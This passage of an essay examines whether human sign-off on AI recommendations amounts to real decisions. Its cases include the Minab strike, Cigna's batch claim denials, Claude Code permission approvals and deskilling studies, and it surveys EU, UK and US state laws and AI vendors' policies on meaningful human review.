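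Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, 2026, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, 2026, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*). The retired general David Petraeus also believes that a person made the final decision, though this is his own assessment rather than a finding.

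All of these accounts could be true at once. Software can process an outdated record as its makers intended and recommend a school, and a person can then approve the recommendation. Saying that a human decided identifies only who had formal authority. The 27 radiologists in the mammogram experiment also made every final decision, including the ones that a wrong suggestion influenced.

The Pentagon began an investigation in March, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, but had not released its findings by 26 November. Until it does, the public won't know who approved the target, how long they had, what evidence they saw or whether any warning reached them. Nobody can say whether a slower process without Maven would have spared the school either, because the record would still have been wrong. It is too early to cite Minab as proof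 that AI advice caused the deaths, though Bloomberg's account describes failures of both time and information.

Evidence from Maven's earlier use is also weak, but it doesn't support the hope that AI makes targeting safer. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined the first experiments in Somalia. It found more civilian harm after the AI was introduced and no evidence that the AI had reduced harm. A change in the number or type of strikes could explain the rise.

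### Mass sign-off

The best-documented civilian case comes from health insurance. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the US insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The company's software compared each test or treatment with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay, and doctors signed refusals for the mismatches in batches.

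Cigna called the report biased. It said that the software was a simple matching tool rather than AI, and that it applied to care patients had already received, so nobody went without treatment. Those are fair points about the harm, though patients could still be billed. But they don't show that the doctors were making the decisions, because nobody can open a medical file in 1.2 seconds, let alone judge whether the software was right. If a rule can settle such claims, the insurer could say openly that software settles them and assign its doctors to the appeals.

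Claude Code, the agent in the farming trial, normally asks permission before it changes a file or runs a command. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users approve 93% of these requests. Like any acceptance rate, this figure doesn't show whether the requests users reject are the harmful ones.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had partly moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something looked wrong. This may be a better use of their attention, but it protects them only from damage they can notice and undo in time.

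Asking fewer questions can make each answer more meaningful. Anthropic reported that confining the agent to certain files and network connections cut permission requests by 84% in its own use. The person then has more reason to read each remaining request, as with the hospital that removed three quarters of its prescribing alerts.

The clearest sign that people lack time is that they decide faster than they could open the evidence. Another sign is that they spend no longer on hard cases than on easy ones. An average can hide both signs, so a supervisor should look at the whole spread of times. Recorded time can also overstate attention, because a file can stay open while the handler does something else.

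An organisation can check its staffing before it buys anything by timing several careful reviewers on ordinary cases. Suppose a proper review of an insurance claim takes nine minutes, and a handler has seven working hours for 140 claims. She can properly review about 47 and has to accept the AI's recommendation on the other 93 without a proper review. Telling her to be more careful won't help, because reviewing all 140 properly would take 21 hours, 14 more than she has. The insurer has to hire more handlers, openly let the AI settle some claims on its own, or accept fewer claims.

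### Information that doesn't come from the AI

Even with plenty of time, a reviewer would have approved the school in Minab as a target if her only source was the record that called it a military site. She would have found that the recommendation matched the record and felt reassured. Information is independent here if it could have contradicted the AI's recommendation when that recommendation was wrong.

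Suppose one site in 100 has an outdated label. Checking the same database again will find none of these errors, however many people do it. If a check against fresh images caught nine in ten of them, only one site in 1,000 would still be wrong. After the strike, US Central Command tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. The additional AI could catch an old label if it checks new images, but it will probably repeat the mistake if it relies on the same records.

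The bail studies give some support to this condition. The Wisconsin judge, who saw defendants at a hearing, did better than the algorithm, while most of the mid-Atlantic judges, who usually decided from a written report, did worse than their algorithm. The two studies differ in too many other ways to prove that the hearing was the reason. The chest X-ray experiment also showed that independent information doesn't guarantee a good decision.

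A reviewer also needs information about the AI, such as which facts it used and where it tends to fail. Without this, she can't tell what it has left out.

If reviewers' written reasons contain only facts that were on the AI's screen, the reviewers may have no independent way to check its recommendations. To find out, the organisation can take 30 decided cases, list the facts behind each decision and trace each fact to its source. Some will turn out to come from the same database as the recommendation, even though they appeared on a different page. The organisation can also test whether reviewers have enough information to catch an error. For example, a hospital can put another patient's scan into a training file and check whether anything else in the file would reveal the mix-up. If nothing would, the hospital has to add a source, and it shouldn't count the missed error against the reviewer.

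### Skill

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can make the remaining human work harder. Designers automate a process because they think operators are unreliable, but they leave operators to do whatever the designers couldn't automate and expect them to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

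Bainbridge gave several reasons why this goes wrong. Manual skills fade without practice, so an experienced operator who has only been watching may have lost hers by the time she takes over. She also hasn't been following the process closely enough to know its present state. And if the organisation installed the machine because it decides better than she does, she can't easily judge whether its decisions are right. Bainbridge noticed that early automated plants relied on operators who had learned the work by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

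Bainbridge's paper is an argument rather than an experiment, and an operator who only watches gets less practice than someone who makes decisions with an AI's advice. *Deskilling* depends on how much of the original work the person still does. A radiologist who reads each image before seeing the AI's answer still practises reading, while one who glances at the marked areas and signs off is closer to Bainbridge's operator.

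The best-known recent evidence is a colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. Doctors use colonoscopy to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Four Polish centres introduced AI that highlights suspected growths on the screen, and doctors then used it for some patients and not for others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

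| | Examinations | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they had already learned the skill. If deskilling caused the whole fall, three months were enough to reduce these experts' detection rate by about a fifth.

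That is a large assumption, because the study compared two periods and didn't randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI. Patients may have differed in ways that the statistical adjustment missed. Doctors were also much busier in the second period, with 1,382 examinations compared with 795 in the first. The third row of the table gives another reason for caution. AI of this kind usually raises detection, yet doctors using it found adenomas less often than the same centres had without it a few months earlier. Heavier workloads or healthier patients could explain both falls. Deskilling could too, if it also made doctors worse at using the AI, but the study can't separate these explanations. A stronger study would also follow similar doctors who never received the AI over the same months.

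Later work has better evidence about people who are still learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a software library that was new to them. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant. On a quiz everyone took afterwards without AI, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, which is the skill a reviewer of AI-written code needs most. But the quiz came straight after a short task, so the experiment can't show what happens over a career.

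How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. Participants who asked it to explain concepts did better on the quiz than those who let it write the code, but they chose how to use it, so they may have been keener to learn. A randomised trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025) with nearly 1,000 Turkish secondary-school pupils had similar results. Pupils who had practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot scored 17% worse on a later exam than pupils who had never had one. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely prevented this loss.

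When AI recommends and a person decides, losing a skill can do harm because the arrangement depends on the person noticing wrong answers. She may also have to work alone when the software fails. Losing a skill does no harm if nobody needs it any more. For example, an insurer's staff can forget how to calculate a premium by hand without endangering anyone.

A fall in unaided accuracy is the most direct sign of deskilling, and an organisation can see it only if staff regularly handle some cases without AI. The organisation should start measuring before the software arrives, because it can't recover the baseline afterwards. A clinic would need about 820 unaided examinations in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop as large as the one in Poland, so small departments will have to pool their results. Unaided cases can also give staff the practice they need to maintain their skills.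 Aviation already does this to some extent. Since 2013, the US regulator has encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions are suitable. Trainees need more of this practice than experts, and perhaps a period at the start without the AI's answers.

### Freedom to disagree

A person can have the time, information and skill to see that a recommendation is wrong and still accept it because the consequences of disagreeing would be too serious for her. The news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers at NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, set staff a target of keeping patients' nursing-home stays within 1% of the length an algorithm predicted. For a predicted stay of 20 days, that leaves a margin of about five hours. UnitedHealth replied that the tool was only a guide and didn't make coverage decisions. If the report is right, the target took away most of the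 freedom staff would have had in using the tool as a guide.

Blame can have the same effect as a target. Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison (2019), the nearest human operator protects the reputation of the technology and its makers by absorbing the blame. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Early accounts stressed the operators' mistakes, but a control room light had suggested that a valve was closed when it was stuck open.

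The best reply to Elish is that operators sometimes have control and fail to use it. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at her phone, and US investigators concluded that she could probably have avoided the crash if she had been watching the road. They also blamed Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the inattention that automation causes. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, but the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She deserved some of the blame. Elish's idea is still useful for asking why so much of it went to her, but it isn't enough to decide how responsibility should be divided.

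The person isn't always blamed, either. The judges Albright studied seem to have had some protection from blame when they followed a lenient recommendation. Doctors who disagree with AI, by contrast, may be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. A worker who expects blame mainly for overrides will tend to approve whatever the AI recommends, even if colleagues later blame her for that too. A fairer policy holds each party responsible for what it could control. The supplier answers for a fault nobody could see from the file, the employer for an impossible caseload, and the reviewer for ignoring evidence she had time to read.

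Ben Green objects to relying on human oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't do what such policies expect of them. In his view, requiring oversight makes matters worse by giving officials a reason to adopt a flawed algorithm and reassure the public that a person is in charge. He would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the planned oversight works, before the public can review the proposal.

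Most of Green's argument holds despite three objections. First, oversight sometimes works. The child-protection screeners in Allegheny County resisted many scores that a technical fault had made wrong. Second, someone who receives an unfair decision may be better off with an imperfect reviewer than with none. Third, governments may not replace a weak oversight rule with Green's stricter one. These objections are strongest where the agency has tested whether reviewers catch errors, which is close to what Green himself proposes, and weakest where a policy merely requires a person's signature.

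A supervisor can check whether staff are treated differently for agreeing with the AI than for disagreeing with it. Two signs are that managers question overrides but never wrong acceptances, and that staff complain about recommendations in private and then sign them. The organisation can take the last 50 overrides and the last 50 wrong acceptances and find out what happened to the people responsible. It can also compare people's first answers with their final ones when a target or a manager's preference favours the AI's recommendation.

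### Finding out which condition is missing

To help tell the four problems apart, the organisation can plant errors in a simulation, change one condition at a time and see when reviewers start to catch the errors.

| Result | Condition that is probably missing |
|---|---|
| Reviewers miss the errors at their normal pace but catch them without a time limit | Time |
| Even experts miss the errors in the usual file but catch them when they can consult other sources | Independent information |
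| Experts catch the errors in the usual file and time, but the regular reviewers don't | Skill |
| Reviewers mark the errors as wrong in an anonymous exercise but accept similar ones at work | Freedom to disagree |

More than one result may apply. The last row is the least certain because reviewers may try harder in a simulation than usual, and people who catch errors in an exercise but miss them at work may be tired rather than afraid. Interviews can help to tell which.

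### What the law counts as a human decision

Legal definitions increasingly require more than a person's signature. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, and disregard or reverse it. Article 26 requires organisations using such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU's "digital omnibus" amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes, so it would not apply to a system like Maven in war.

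Article 14 describes what a person must be able to do, but not when a particular decision counts as human. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closer, by restricting decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. European regulators' guidelines say that an organisation can't avoid the article through token human involvement. Under the guidelines, the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

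Under the SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, an organisation can't escape this test by splitting the work between two companies. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it had only supplied a score and that a bank had made the decision to refuse a loan. The Court of Justice held that the scoring was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on the score. The court did not specify how much reliance counts as strong. An AI supplier therefore can't rely on a customer's formal sign-off without knowing how the customer's staff treat its scores.

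In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated when there is no "meaningful human involvement". The Information Commissioner's Office, the data-protection regulator, says in its guidance that reviewers should weigh the AI's recommendation, consider other factors and be able to go against it. If reviewers routinely agree with the AI and can't show that they really assessed its output, the regulator may treat their decisions as solely automated. It also suggests giving reviewers deliberately misleading data to see whether they disagree, which is a version of the planted-error test.

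Two American states will apply new rules from 1 January 2027. California's rules cover a system only if the business uses its output without human involvement (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026). A person counts as involved if they know how to interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

Colorado assumes the opposite. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers AI that "materially influences" decisions about jobs, loans, insurance, health care and several other matters. The attorney general adopted rules on 19 November 2026, which Staney (2026) quotes in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*. If an employer looks at a score, rank or recommendation before or during a hiring decision, the rules presume that it influenced the decision unless the employer proves otherwise.

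In the rules' example, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews the candidates and also sees their AI scores. The presumption applies, but she can probably rebut it with evidence of her review. A manager who hires the top name on the list without looking at anything else can't rebut it. The table compares what the laws and guidelines require of the person.

| | Time | Information besides the output | Skill | Freedom to disagree |
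|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Not named | Not named | Competence and training | Authority and the ability to override |
| European guidelines on GDPR Article 22 | Not named | All the relevant data | Competence | Authority to change the decision |
| California | Not named | Other relevant information | Knows how to interpret the output | Authority to change the decision |
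| Colorado, to rebut the presumption | The time "reasonably necessary" | Substantial information, reviewed independently | Expertise in the subject | Authority to conduct her own review |

Colorado's test is the only one in the table that mentions time, so it is the hardest to pass by approving decisions in bulk. But it also accepts as evidence a decision that went against the AI's output, which might encourage employers to reject a few top-ranked candidates just to have overrides on record. Overrides show that someone was free to disagree but not that she decided well, as the bail judges demonstrated. One option in the August draft would have accepted better proof. According to the employment law firm Ogletree, it would have let employers rebut the presumption by showing that the decider had recorded a judgement before seeing the output.

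If the employer can't rebut the presumption, it must send a rejected candidate an explanation of the AI's role within 30 days. Staney adds that a candidate who asks for human review must get a confirmation within 10 days and a result within 45, and that AI may not assist the reviewer. By law, the reviewer must consider the primary evidence, have training and not default to the system's output. The ban on AI assistance makes the reviewer somewhat like the tie-breaker in the earlier experiments, although she will usually know that the first decision was a rejection. The law requires the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which is a large exception.

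In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked the state on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce to narrow the presumption and delay the duties by at least a year. The rules' practical force is uncertain for now. Staney noted on 3 December that they were adopted but not yet final, and a court order has suspended enforcement until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and businesses have 60 days to correct a violation.

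### What AI companies require of their customers

Contracts can require a human decision even where the law doesn't. Anthropic's September 2025 usage policy covers advice and decisions that directly affect consumers in areas such as law, health care, insurance, finance, employment and housing. A qualified professional in the field must review the content or decision before it becomes final, and the customer must tell people that it is using AI.

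OpenAI's policy of October 2025 prohibits customers from automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review. These areas include law enforcement, migration and essential government services. The policy sets no qualifications for the reviewer, except that legal, medical and other advice that normally requires a licence must involve a licensed professional.

Anthropic's policy is stricter about who reviews decisions, and OpenAI's applies to more kinds of decision. Neither sets a minimum review time, requires the reviewer to consult a source besides the AI, or protects a reviewer who disagrees with it. A doctor who signed an AI's refusals in 1.2 seconds each might therefore satisfy the wording of both. An organisation can't treat compliance with its supplier's policy as evidence that its staff really decide.

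### Records that would prove a real decision

A file needs more than a signature to show that a person really decided. It has to record what she thought before the AI could influence her and what she did afterwards. Suppose a claims handler opens a water damage claim at 10.02, looks at the photographs and records at 10.07 that the insurer should pay. The software then shows its recommendation, which is to refuse the claim because the policy excludes floods. She opens the plumber's report, finds that a pipe had burst and pays the claim at 10.12, with a one-line reason that cites the report. The file shows that she had time, used a source other than the AI and was able to disagree with it.

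A file in which she ends up agreeing with the AI can be just as convincing. If she had first written "pay" and then changed her mind because the report described a flooded river, the record would show what persuaded her. But it takes records from many cases, not just one, to show that she has the skill to catch errors or that disagreeing is safe for her.

| Record | Condition it supports | How it could mislead |
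|---|---|---|
| The number of cases per reviewer, with the time spent on each | Time | People leave files open while they do something else |
| Her first answer, with proof that she gave it before seeing the recommendation | Independent judgement | She enters anything to unlock the screen |
| The evidence she opened, and where it came from | Independent information | Opening a document isn't reading it |
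| Her reason for switching to the AI's answer or overriding it | Independent information and skill | She copies the AI's explanation |
| Results on planted errors, sound recommendations and cases without AI | Skill | She tries harder when she expects a test |
| What managers did after overrides and after wrong acceptances | Freedom to disagree | Managers apply pressure without writing it down |
| The recommendation as it appeared on her screen, with the AI's version | All four, since it shows what she was responding to | A saved summary leaves out what she actually saw |

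Existing law requires only part of this. Colorado law requires organisations to keep records showing their compliance, such as software versions and change logs, for three years. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a graduate student's comment on the state's rules, proposed keeping records of what human reviewers actually considered.

Detailed records are meant to show that staff can decide freely, but they can also make staff less free to do so. A handler who thinks her manager will use the timings to rank her may work faster, and one who expects a penalty for a wrong first answer may enter whatever she thinks the AI will recommend. The organisation should therefore use the pooled figures to adjust caseloads, sources and training, and open an individual's file only after an appeal or a serious error. Staff should be able to see their own records, including how often they were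 right when they disagreed with the AI.
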